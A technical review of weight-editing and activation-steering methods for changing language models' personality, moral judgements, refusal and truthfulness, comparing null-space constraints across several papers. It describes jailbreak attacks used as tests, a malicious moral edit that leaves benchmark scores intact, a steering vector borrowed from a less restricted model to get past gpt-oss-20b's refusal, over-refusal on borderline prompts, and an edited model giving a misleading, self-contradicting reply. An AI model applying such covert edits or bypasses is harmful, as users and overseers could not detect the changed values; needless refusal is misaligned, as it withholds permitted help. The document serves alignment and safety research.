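*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in two models using steering vectors. It called a trait *natural* if the model already showed it strongly without steering, *steerable* if a vector could strengthen it from a lower level, and *intractable* if their method couldn't produce a useful effect. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. Sycophancy was steerable in both models.

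They then added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. They counted a trait as weakened if its score fell more than 20 points below its best score under its own vector alone, on a scale of 100. The table divides the pairs by type:

| Pair | Both traits survived | One weakened the other | Both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
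| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A third of the pairs of steerable traits collapsed, but no pair that included a natural trait did. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to change sycophancy and keep the model's default virtues, though a natural trait already scores at least 70 without steering, so its score can stay high even if its own vector does nothing.

Some pairs may have collapsed because the combined disturbance was too large, rather than because the two traits use the same directions. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at maximum strength in a single layer and didn't compare them with random vectors of the same size. The pairwise test also strengthened both traits, whereas an edit against sycophancy would weaken one trait and leave the others alone.

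The audit also gives a reason to doubt that any list of known trait directions is complete. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples needed to compute a vector, so the standard method could not find one. Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a less restricted version of the model and added it to the original. This raised the average evil score to as high as 62 out of 100, although individual replies varied widely. An editor who protects only the directions found by prompting a model could miss others like this one.

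### What carries over to weight edits

AlphaEdit's projector acts on keys, so it can't directly use a persona subspace from the residual stream. An editor would have to repeat the analysis on the keys of the matrix being edited, which would probably be harder for a trait than for a conditional behaviour such as refusal.

The choice of layer may also have to change. AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, but in the same model *DPN-LE* finds clear separation between high- and low-trait keys only from layer 12 onwards. In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, Ju and colleagues' readability score already averaged 0.88 in layers 4 to 7, out of a maximum of about 1.10. Personality is therefore partly readable in the layers AlphaEdit edits, but traits might be easier to separate from one another in later layers.

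Directions in the residual stream are easier to use in an output-side constraint, because the output of W goes there. Nadaf tested a close analogue in a separate experiment, fine-tuning only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removing the persona subspace from their gradients so that the updates couldn't write along it. With this constraint, 26.6 per cent of replies were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without it.

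A plausible explanation for the contrast with the activation experiment is that removing the subspace from activations also removes whatever earlier layers contributed to it, while constraining the gradient blocks only direct contributions from the weight changes. An update can still write in another direction that later layers convert into the persona direction. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is imperfect, and a single small edit might cause less of this conversion than full fine-tuning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trait will stay unchanged just because an update doesn't write along its direction.

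Editing the weights after fine-tuning didn't remove the misalignment either. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the persona direction to the model's activations. It took the same dose as before the edit to make misaligned answers more likely. About 97 per cent of the persona subspace extracted from the edited model lay within the subspace that the edit was supposed to remove. In another test, the persona component made up only 0.3 per cent of the weight change from fine-tuning, so subtracting it made little difference.

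Directions taken from weight changes may work better. Nadaf built a second subspace from the weight updates of the three published misaligned models, and prevented a new fine-tune from changing the weights within it. The model's preference for misaligned answers, measured in log probability, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The evidence for an effect was borderline when Nadaf treated each prompt as one observation (p = 0.052). The constraint also made the model much worse at portraying a capable bad character on request. Its score fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the score with the random constraint was 9.56.

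## Fact-editing methods tried on personality, morals, refusal and truthfulness

Editing a trait requires choosing the token at which to read the key and what the new value vector should make the model write. These choices affect which prompts the edit can apply to, even before any constraint is added.

In most attempts, the trait is written as a sentence that stops just before the key word. Gradient descent then searches for the value vector that makes the model complete the sentence as intended, just as it would for a factual edit with the target "Marseille". Hwang and colleagues do this for personality. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits moral choices, with a situation or an action as the subject. Sun and colleagues, who adapted AlphaEdit to refusal, skip the search and copy activations from replies that already show the behaviour.

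| Edit | Where the key comes from | What the value vector should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Personality (Hwang and colleagues) | "I" or "me" in a first-person answer | One word of the wanted answer, such as "factual" |
| Moral behaviour (Huang and colleagues) | A described situation | The action the model should take |
| Moral judgement (Huang and colleagues) | A described action | The verdict on that action |
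| Refusal (Sun and colleagues) | Harmful prompts | The layer's own output during refusals |

A null-space constraint should affect these choices differently. The word "I" is so common that its key probably lies mostly within the preserved directions. A phrase such as "discussing group project contributions", from one of the moral scenarios, is about as rare as the subject of a fact, so its key probably has a larger part outside those directions. But an edit at that phrase should affect only one kind of situation, not the model's values in general.

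### Editing personality at the word "I"

Hwang and colleagues base their method, PALETTE, on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four either-or preferences, such as Thinking or Feeling. They write 12 edit requests for each of the eight poles. In one request, the answer begins "I usually feel more persuaded by", and the editor searches for a value vector at "I" that makes the model continue with "factual" instead of "emotionally". It then updates one feed-forward matrix in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B using r-ROME, a version of ROME meant to be more stable over repeated edits. All 12 edits take about 27 seconds.

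Twelve edits at one word can interfere with one another. ROME gives the edited key exactly its new value vector, so if "I" had the same key in every request, each edit would erase the one before. The keys differ to some extent because each "I" follows a different question, but the results suggest a limit to how many edits help. The score for Thinking on Qwen rose from 36.5 per cent to 51.5 with four requests and 62.0 with twelve, then fell to 60.1 with sixteen. The other three poles also scored slightly lower with sixteen requests than with twelve.

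To obtain these scores, Hwang and colleagues had the models respond to messages from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. GPT-4o then rated each reply as a split between the two poles, for example 70 per cent Thinking and 30 per cent Feeling. The table gives the average change in the targeted pole's score, in percentage points, across all eight poles.

| Model | r-ROME | MEMIT |
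|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +11.5 | +1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.4 | +2.0 |

On Qwen, thinking rose by 25.5 points, more than a quarter of r-ROME's total gain on that model. On Mistral, extraversion rose by less than 1 point, and telling the original model which personality to show worked better than the edit for every pole. On Qwen, the edit beat the instruction for five of the eight poles. The edit also beat fine-tuning on 10,000 to 23,000 examples for three poles on Qwen and four on Mistral, which is impressive because it used only 12 sentences.

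They also edited the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality. On Mistral, agreeableness fell from 85.4 to 65.2 per cent and neuroticism rose from 21.6 to 34.2, as intended.

Hwang and colleagues think MEMIT did worse because it generalises too rigidly for something as varied as personality. Its protection of old keys may also have contributed, since MEMIT can make only part of a change that ROME would make in full. PALETTE's formula includes ROME's covariance matrix, which limits the effect on other keys, but the published settings turn that adjustment off. If the actual runs used those settings, nothing in the update protected old keys. The edit would then spread to other tokens according to their keys' unadjusted overlap with the key for "I", which would help it reach more replies but also increase the spillover.

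The evidence on spillover is limited. GPT-4o rated the edited Qwen models' replies for naturalness and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and seven of the eight edits left both scores close to the original or above it. The exception was Perceiving, the pole for spontaneity and flexibility, where naturalness fell from 4.08 to 3.64 and coherence from 4.06 to 3.78. The Perceiving edit also lowered the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test, from 14 to 10 per cent. Hwang and colleagues call the HumanEval differences negligible, but the test can't show much damage to a model that solved so few problems before editing.

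They also say that the Perceiving edit did the same harm to Mistral. However, the table of Mistral results repeats the Qwen figures exactly, including the scores of the unedited model. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to match on 27 numbers, so this looks like a copying error. The quality of the edited Mistral models is therefore effectively unknown.

No experiment measures what editing one trait does to the others, though one comes close. When Hwang and colleagues edited Qwen for introversion and Thinking together, the two scores reached 66.5 and 65.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 and 62.0 in the main experiment, where each trait was edited alone. One explanation is that requests for introversion also push the model towards Thinking, and vice versa. Scoring the introversion-only model's existing replies for Thinking would test this.

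Hwang and colleagues also told the edited models to show the opposite personality. On three of the four preferences, the edited models' replies stayed closer to an even split between the poles than the original model's did. Hwang and colleagues count this as robustness, but someone who wants a model to take on any role a user asks for would count it as spillover, because the edit made the model worse at following an instruction.

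Mao and colleagues edit the personality behind a model's opinion on one topic and measure spillover only on other topics. They report it as drawdown, which is higher when the edited model's predictions on those topics have got worse. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weight editor MEND had a drawdown of 0.8, against 14.1 for a method that puts examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. But even with incoherent text excluded, only 29.8 per cent of the MEND model's opinions showed the intended personality, which is no better than guessing among the three options. The figure for the prompted model was 72.0 per cent. MEND's low drawdown is therefore not evidence of a precise edit, since an editor that fails to change the target can easily leave everything else unchanged.

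### Editing moral behaviour and moral judgement

Huang and colleagues treat ethical conduct as a set of associations that an editor can rewrite. What they call behaviour-as-target editing changes what the model would do in a given situation. For example, if the model is asked how it would behave when discussing a group project, an edit could make it say it would credit its teammates or exaggerate its own part. Judgement-as-target editing changes how the model judges a given action.

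They test both on BehaviorBench, a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios in ten sets of about a hundred. The scenarios fall into three tiers of increasing difficulty: everyday social norms, fairly clear moral judgements, and dilemmas. Only the two sets from the existing MoralChoice collection offer a choice between actions, so the behaviour edits use those and the judgement edits use the other eight. GPT-4.1 condensed each MoralChoice situation into a short phrase, to give the editing method something like a subject, and wrote a question containing exactly that phrase.

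The main experiments compare ROME with a limited form of fine-tuning and with in-context editing, which puts the wanted answer in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Additional runs include MEMIT, LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) and GRACE, which stores its edits in an added component without changing the original weights. Neither set includes AlphaEdit. On nine open-weight models, ROME and fine-tuning reliably produced both benevolent and malicious target answers, and neither kind was clearly easier to produce. Huang and colleagues report these results in bar charts without exact values.

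They then made a single edit and measured the model's accuracy on other moral scenarios. Accuracy shifted broadly at every tier. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to steer a model's whole moral outlook, but their own definition of a successful edit requires every output outside the edited scenario to stay the same. By that definition, the shift is a large spillover, since a developer who wanted to correct one bad moral judgment would have changed many others.

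The scenarios have balanced labels, so a model that called every action wrong would score about 50 per cent. A malicious edit could lower accuracy to that level just by making one answer more likely in every scenario, without making the model prefer bad actions. A score well below 50 per cent would be much stronger evidence of changed values. Some labels are also disputable. In one dilemma, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and refusal is labelled the good action.

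These changes barely affected scores on general tests. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B before and after ROME edits, averaged over five edits in each direction.

| Test | Before | After malicious edits | After benevolent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about facts) | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| NaturalQuestions (questions about facts) | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
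| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

The arithmetic scores are hard to believe. Huang and colleagues report an original score of 99.6 per cent, but Sun and colleagues measured 74.7 per cent on GSM8K for the same version of Llama 3 8B, so the test Huang and colleagues ran may not have been measuring arithmetic. The other three tests are more credible, and they support the warning that a malicious edit could go unnoticed. They also show that an unchanged knowledge score is weak evidence against spillover between values.

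Huang and colleagues compared different kinds of moral judgement and found that verdicts about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, while verdicts about duty were harder. The comparison does not show whether an edit about justice also alters verdicts about duty.

A null-space constraint looks promising for a moral edit to one scenario. In the edited layer, a ROME update changes other scenarios only through tokens whose keys overlap with the edited one. If an editor put the keys of many other scenarios in the preserved set, the projection would remove most of that overlap. Even a small remainder could matter, since Nadaf's experiments suggest that one shared persona subspace influences bad advice in several domains, but the editor could measure the remaining shift on scenarios left out of the preserved set. The same constraint would be useless to someone who wants the global shift,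 because it would preserve the outputs that have to change.

### AlphaEdit's direct test on refusal and truthfulness

AlphaEdit is also missing from the personality experiments by Hwang's and Mao's groups. Nobody seems to have published a null-space weight edit of a Big Five trait or a moral value that also measures other traits, though a limited search could have missed one. The nearest direct test is an appendix to *Steer2Edit*, in which Sun and colleagues use AlphaEdit as a rival to their own method. For refusal, they proceed as follows:

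1. Run the model on harmful prompts and collect the keys of one feed-forward layer as K₁.
2. Collect that layer's outputs from refusals as the value vectors V₁.
3. Run the model on harmless prompts from Alpaca and collect the keys as K₀.
4. Compute the projector P from K₀K₀ᵀ.
5. Add the following update to the layer's second matrix, W:

(V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀP (K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹P

This is AlphaEdit's formula for a first batch of edits. The extra P at the end makes no difference, because the rest of the update already responds only to directions that P keeps. The layer is a third of the way up the model, about the tenth of 32 in both models tested.

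The refusal experiments used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, and harmful requests from AdvBench. Two jailbreak attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM, added text to each request meant to stop the model from refusing. The refusal score is the average across the two attacks. The truthfulness experiments used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and TruthfulQA, and measured how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. General ability is the average accuracy on three tests of arithmetic, programming and common sense. All figures are percentages.

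| Model and target | Editor | Target score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusal | None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | None | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 39.9 | 66.3 |
| | Steer2Edit | 53.1 | 62.7 |

AlphaEdit had almost no effect. Refusal went from 70.0 to 69.6 per cent under the GCG attack and from 29.8 to 30.9 per cent under the ADV-LLM attack, and the score on a second truthfulness test, Expert-FACTOR, went from 41.5 to 40.7. Steer2Edit raised both target scores substantially but reduced ability somewhat.

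### Was the constraint too restrictive?

Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are "too restrictive for behavioral control". They may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because two explanations fit the scores. P may have removed nearly all of the update, leaving both refusal and general ability unchanged. Or the edit may have changed the layer's output for harmful prompts as intended, and that output may not control refusal. The method is designed to protect harmless prompts in either case.

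Two checks would separate these explanations. One is to run the same edit without the projector. If refusal still doesn't change, the constraint isn't the cause. The other is to measure how much of the wanted change in output the update achieved on the harmful keys. For a single key, this share equals s/(s + λ). A share near zero without the projector would suggest that the ridge term is the cause. Yang and colleagues found that this term accounted for most of the preservation in fact edits. Sun and colleagues report neither check.

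They also don't report how many prompts went into K₀ or where they set the cut-off for small eigenvalues, and these settings largely determine how restrictive the constraint is. Keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 entries. If K₀ held 500 keys, P could remove at most 500 directions (4.5 per cent of the total). If it held the keys of every token in thousands of prompts, K₀K₀ᵀ could have full rank, and with a very low cut-off P might leave almost no room for edits. Without these numbers, it is hard to judge whether the constraint itself is too restrictive.

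The value vectors give another reason to expect failure. AlphaEdit normally finds them by gradient descent, so the editor knows they work before changing any weights. Sun and colleagues instead take the layer's outputs from refusals and assign them to keys from prompts. These outputs normally occur when a refusal is already under way, so producing them in response to a request may not make the model refuse. Much of the gap V₁ − WK₁ may reflect the difference between processing a request and generating a reply, which would exist even if the model were going to refuse anyway.

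LLaMA-2-7B-Chat probably would have refused many of these requests without the edit. The refusals that Sun and colleagues use for their steering vectors are the model's own answers to harmful AdvBench prompts. If the edit used the same prompts without a jailbreak attack, it trained the model on cases it already handled, while the test prompts contained extra text that changed the keys. The appendix doesn't specify which form of the prompts they used. For truthfulness, it doesn't describe the keys, the value vectors or the preserved set at all, so the second null result is even harder to interpret.

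Sun and colleagues blame the null space only in the caption of the results table. In the text of the appendix, they argue instead that editing one feed-forward layer is too local, because refusal depends on attention and feed-forward blocks throughout the model. Fang and colleagues edited five layers even to change facts.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They restricted Steer2Edit to either attention heads or feed-forward neurons and varied the strength of the edit. For refusal, attention edits alone came close to the best results, while feed-forward edits alone gave much smaller gains and often damaged general ability sooner. The pattern was similar for truthfulness. The best edits for refusal made large changes to a few attention heads, mostly in later layers, and barely changed the feed-forward neurons. This suggests that updating one feed-forward matrix in the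 first half of the model would do little, with or without a projector.

Feed-forward layers may still be able to control refusal, though. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also ran AUSteer, which selects individual activation units and multiplies them by a constant while the model generates text. Multiplying 100 feed-forward units by six raised refusal on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 49.9 to 77.2 per cent and lowered general ability from 35.5 to 30.2. If these units are entries of the key or of the block's output, changing W could have the same effect, because multiplying an entry by six is the same as multiplying the corresponding column or row of W by six. AUSteer had no constraint and wasn't limited to one layer chosen in advance. The null result could therefore come from the choice of layer, the copied value vectors or the projection.

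General ability can also be preserved without strict protection. One variant of Steer2Edit sets each component's input direction to the one its weight matrix amplifies most. Refusal rose to 66.4 per cent while general ability fell only to 34.4, so this model can become noticeably harder to jailbreak with little loss on these tests. AlphaSteer, which applies a null-space constraint to steering instead of weight editing, also increased refusal, which is evidence against a general claim that such constraints block behavioural change.

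### What the stronger edits cost

Steer2Edit scored 88.2 per cent on refusing jailbreaks, but it is a poor example of a contained edit because general ability fell by 7.5 points, about a fifth of the original model's score. Common sense fell from 54.2 to 45.0 per cent, programming from 28.3 to 20.1 and arithmetic from 24.1 to 18.9.

The loss of general ability varies a lot between models. On LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, refusal rose from 66.6 to 97.0 per cent, but general ability fell by 16 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that also handles images, refusal rose from 73.9 to 98.2 per cent and general ability fell by only 0.6 points. Changing refusal therefore does not require a loss as large as that on the LLaMA models, although nobody has explained why the loss on Qwen was so small.

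The data used to build the steering vector also matter. For the truthfulness vector, Sun and colleagues used the language model QwQ-32B to label 408 replies as truthful or not. When they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.6 and kept everything else the same, the two models' labels matched on 83.8 per cent of the replies. The new labels produced a slightly smaller gain on TruthfulQA, from 40.3 to 50.6 per cent, but general ability ended at 66.3 instead of 62.7, just above the unedited model's 65.8. Cleaner labels seem to have reduced the spillover into general ability without any projector, though the evidence is limited to one model and one change of judge.

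The steering vector for refusal has a more obvious flaw, because it is computed by comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to everyday ones. These two groups differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refused, so the edit could make the model more cautious about dangerous-sounding topics in general.

Results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound borderline but are safe to answer, show some sign of this. On a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already refused 60.1 per cent before any edit, and Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4 per cent. Ordinary steering caused more unnecessary refusals for the same benefit. At a similar rate of unnecessary refusals, 65.8 per cent, it raised the refusal of jailbreaks only to 60.5 per cent.

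Sun and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit on OR-Bench, but AlphaEdit left refusal almost unchanged, so the test would have shown little. For an edit that does change refusal, prompts like OR-Bench's would be a better preserved set than Alpaca's everyday instructions, which probably include few harmless questions that a model could mistake for dangerous ones.

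## Changing refusal while protecting ordinary prompts

AlphaEdit barely changed refusal in Sun and colleagues' test, but two other methods have changed it a lot with the same kind of projector. AlphaSteer adds a refusal direction to the model's activations during generation, without changing the weights. Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) edits the weights using reinforcement learning. Both protect ordinary prompts or tasks, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks stayed close to their original values with either method.

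### How AlphaSteer confines refusal to harmful prompts

An ordinary steering vector for refusal shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, so a model steered strongly enough to resist jailbreaks also refuses harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix. Multiplying an activation by this matrix should give the refusal vector if the prompt is harmful and almost nothing if it is benign. They build one matrix for each steered layer:

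1. Run the model on 720 harmful prompts and sort them by whether it refuses. The refusal vector r is the average activation on the refused prompts minus the average on the others.
2. Run the model on about 14,000 benign prompts and collect their activations as the columns of a matrix H₀.
3. Find the eigenvectors of H₀H₀ᵀ and build the projector P from the 60 per cent with the smallest eigenvalues.
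4. Collect the activations for 2,000 harmful prompts as a matrix H₁, and find the matrix M that brings MPH₁ closest to r in every column, with a ridge term.
5. During generation, replace each activation h in the steered layers with h + cMPh, where c is the strength of the steering.

All the activations in steps 1 to 4 come from the last token of the prompt. The solution to step 4 has the same structure as AlphaEdit's update:

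M = RH₁ᵀP (PH₁H₁ᵀP + λP)⁺

Every column of R is r, λ is the ridge coefficient (10 here), and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, used because P makes the matrix in brackets singular.

Since the columns of R are all the same, the formula simplifies. MP equals rgᵀ for a single vector g, so the steering adds

c(gᵀh)r

The direction of the change is always r. The prompt affects only the amount, gᵀh, which should be near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for benign ones. AlphaSteer therefore combines a linear detector of harmful prompts with an ordinary steering vector. The projection makes the detector insensitive to the directions that benign prompts use most.

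Steer2Edit's updates also take this form, with one vector for the input and one for the output. AlphaSteer's refusal vector is less likely than Steer2Edit's to pick up differences in subject matter, because both groups of prompts in step 1 are harmful.

Sheng and colleagues prove that MPH₀ = 0, which would leave the activations for all the sampled benign prompts unchanged. The proof assumes that the eigenvectors used to build P all have eigenvalues of exactly zero. In practice, P uses those with the smallest 60 per cent of eigenvalues, which are small but not zero, so the activations still change somewhat. The proof also covers only the last token of each prompt, not the tokens of the reply.

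### What AlphaSteer gained and lost

Sheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 100 harmful questions, disguised with seven kinds of jailbreak attack that were absent from the training data. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not. The ability score averages four tests: general instructions, school arithmetic, harder maths, and XSTest's 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table also lists XSTest separately, and all figures are percentages.

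| Model | Steering | Attacks refused | Ability | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0 | 67.1 | 92.4 |
| | Fixed vector | 100.0 | 29.1 | 4.0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 67.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 77.6 | 97.2 |
| | Fixed vector | 100.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 75.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 63.8 | 82.0 |
| | Fixed vector | 99.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
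| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 62.4 | 79.2 |

AlphaSteer scored a few points lower on refusal than the fixed vector but kept nearly all of the ability that the fixed vector destroyed. Four rival methods (Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, CAST and Circuit Breaker) had lower average refusal than AlphaSteer on every model. CAST also steers only when it detects a harmful prompt, but Sheng and colleagues found that most maths problems crossed its detection threshold, and models steered with CAST scored zero on both maths tests. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals, with the same amount of data, raised refusal to only 68.6 per cent and lowered ability to 56.9.

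The maths tests used only 100 questions each, so differences of a point or two mean little. The measured gain in refusal depends on which model judges the responses. On Llama, the gain was 44 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but 28 points (from 71.0 to 99.3 per cent) with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier.

The fixed vector isn't a clean test of the projection, since using it removes the learned matrix as well. A better test is to vary the share of directions that P keeps. Sheng and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries:

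| Directions kept by P | Attacks refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 42.1 |

In the last row, P removes only about 41 directions and ability falls by 25 points, so preserving ability in this edit depends on the projection. For fact edits, Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default projector also removes only a few dozen directions, and that switching it off made little difference. A refusal edit seems to need a much stricter projector than a fact edit.

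The first row is more surprising because refusal still rises by 34 points even though P removes nine tenths of the directions. Harmful prompts evidently have a usable component even in the directions that benign prompts use least. Nobody has shown this for a trait such as sycophancy.

### How NSPO projects each training step

AlphaSteer needs an extra matrix in every steered layer for as long as the model runs. A developer who wants a lasting change to the weights could use NSPO instead, which Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. NSPO modifies an existing algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A training step goes as follows:

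1. The model writes several replies to one prompt from a safety dataset.
2. Llama Guard 4, another safety classifier, provides a reward for each reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that better replies than usual get a positive weight.
4. It computes the gradient G for each weight matrix W, which gives the change that would most quickly make the better replies more likely.
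5. It replaces G with GP and takes a small step.

The projector P comes from a matrix K of the inputs to W when the original model reads 1,000 samples of common-sense, maths and coding text. Unlike AlphaSteer's benign sample, K includes an input for every token. Niu and colleagues discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.0005 and build P from the rest. They derive the constraint for any linear layer, whether in a feed-forward or an attention block.

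If PK = 0, no step changes WK, and neither does the sum of thousands of steps. Niu and colleagues also prove that the projection can't turn a helpful step into a harmful one. If Û contains the kept eigenvectors, the overlap between the original gradient and the projected one is

⟨G, GP⟩ = ‖GÛ‖²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never makes the safety objective worse. But the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the whole gradient lies in the protected directions, GÛ is zero and the step does nothing.

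Both results assume plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can move an update back out of the null space. Adam-NSCL avoids this by projecting after the rescaling, whereas NSPO projects the gradient. The preservation result also requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. In two-dimensional maps of Qwen's internal states, the states for general prompts moved about as far under NSPO as under standard GRPO. These maps are a crude measure, but they suggest the protection is only approximate.

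### What NSPO gained and lost

Niu and colleagues used NSPO to train the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 11,000 examples from a public safety dataset. They compared it with eight other training methods, which used the whole dataset of about 27,000 examples. The table gives averages over the seven safety and seven ability benchmarks they report, and includes two of the other methods, BFPO and W-DOOR. BFPO learns from human preferences about both safety and helpfulness, and W-DOOR combines training on safe replies with unlearning of harmful ones.

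| Model | Training | Harmful replies (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.7 | 43.6 |
| | BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 |
| | W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 |
| | NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| | BFPO | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| | NSPO | 3.2 | 59.1 |

W-DOOR made Qwen almost as safe as NSPO did, but lowered the model's score on school arithmetic by 24 points. The largest drop under NSPO was 2.9 points, for Llama on an instruction-following test. The safety gains on Llama could only be small on five of the seven safety benchmarks, because the original model already gave harmful replies less than 4 per cent of the time on those. Most of the improvement in the average came from SORRY-Bench, where the rate of harmful replies fell from 34 to 17 per cent.

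Niu and colleagues tested NSPO with the ablation that Sun and colleagues' test lacked. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which NSPO drops. When Niu and colleagues trained with neither the penalty nor NSPO's projection, safety was strong but general ability fell significantly. Using only the penalty restored general ability but lost much of the safety gain. Using only the projection preserved both general ability and the safety gain, and added about 4 seconds to each training step on Llama.

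The choice of preserved text made surprisingly little difference. Niu and colleagues built P for Qwen from code alone, maths alone, general instructions alone or a mixture. They also varied the number of samples from 512 to 2,048 and the cut-off by a factor of 100. The average over the seven ability tests always stayed between 58.8 and 59.4, and a projector made from code protected maths about as well as one made from maths. Perhaps the few directions that most tasks depend on can be found from any ordinary text.

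None of the 14 benchmarks tests unnecessary refusal, so a model that had become overcautious about harmless questions that sound alarming could still have scored well. NSPO also rewards safe replies whether or not they refuse the request. In one sample, the trained Qwen wrote a misleading post about Pearl Harbor, as the prompt requested, and then added a note calling the post inaccurate. In the note, it first denied that there had been clear warnings of the attack and then mentioned significant intelligence failures. A safety classifier might well approve of that reply even though it is not a good example of honesty.

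### Two variants that act during generation

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes NullSteer, which applies nearly the same method as AlphaSteer to models that read images as well as text. It steers one layer and protects benign pairs of images and text. The strongest attack on MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 7.3 per cent of attempts with NullSteer, compared with 9.1 per cent with ASTRA, the best competing method. Zhu and colleagues add a term to the regression to suppress directions linked to harmful images, but as printed the term pulls the steering towards those directions, so the formula may contain a sign error.

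*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the projector differently. At each token, a small network trained on human preferences guides the choice of a control signal, and the projector removes from that signal the main directions of the final-layer activations for neutral prompts. This limits the signal's direction, but neutral prompts can still receive a signal, and a signal orthogonal to a neutral activation can still change the output. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the signal is (0, 1), and the model scores a possible next word by adding the two entries. Adding the signal doubles the word's score from 1 to 2. Dang and colleagues report safer, more coherent and more varied replies on Vicuna-7B and Qwen-7B, but if replies to neutral prompts are preserved, the projection alone doesn't explain why.

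| Method | What it changes | What it protects | What the projector limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | Activations during generation | Benign prompts | Which prompts the steering affects |
| NSPO | Weights | Common-sense, maths and coding text | Which inputs the update affects |
| NullSteer | Activations during generation | Benign images with text | Which prompts the steering affects |
| DNAlign | Activations during generation | Neutral prompts | The direction of the change |

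Junfeng Fang, first author on the AlphaEdit paper, also co-wrote the AlphaSteer, NullSteer and DNAlign papers. The fourth method, NSPO, comes from a separate group.

### Harmful, benign and borderline prompts

Null-space constraints suit edits to refusal because refusal depends on the prompt. Harmful and benign prompts produce different activations, so protecting the benign ones need not block the edit.

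Sheng and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, P removed between 96 and 99 per cent of the squared length of benign test prompts' activations, depending on the layer. They don't give this figure for harmful prompts, but AlphaSteer produced much longer steering vectors for harmful prompts than for benign ones, especially in deeper layers. The protection extended to maths prompts even when the 900 maths problems were left out of the benign sample. The share that P removed for maths prompts fell only from 97 to 92 per cent, and Llama's maths scores didn't fall, although Qwen lost 4 points on school arithmetic.

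Borderline prompts are a harder test because they resemble harmful prompts but should be answered. AlphaSteer did well on them. Of the 250 XSTest questions, Llama answered 3 fewer than before, Qwen 4 fewer and Gemma 7 fewer. AlphaSteer may have done well partly because the benign sample included 4,000 prompts from Coconot, a dataset about when models should decline a request.

This success depended on a large sample of benign prompts. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest's borderline questions that Llama answered fell from 91 to 58 per cent, while its score on school arithmetic fell only from 84 to 78. The borderline questions were presumably affected more because they are closer to harmful prompts.

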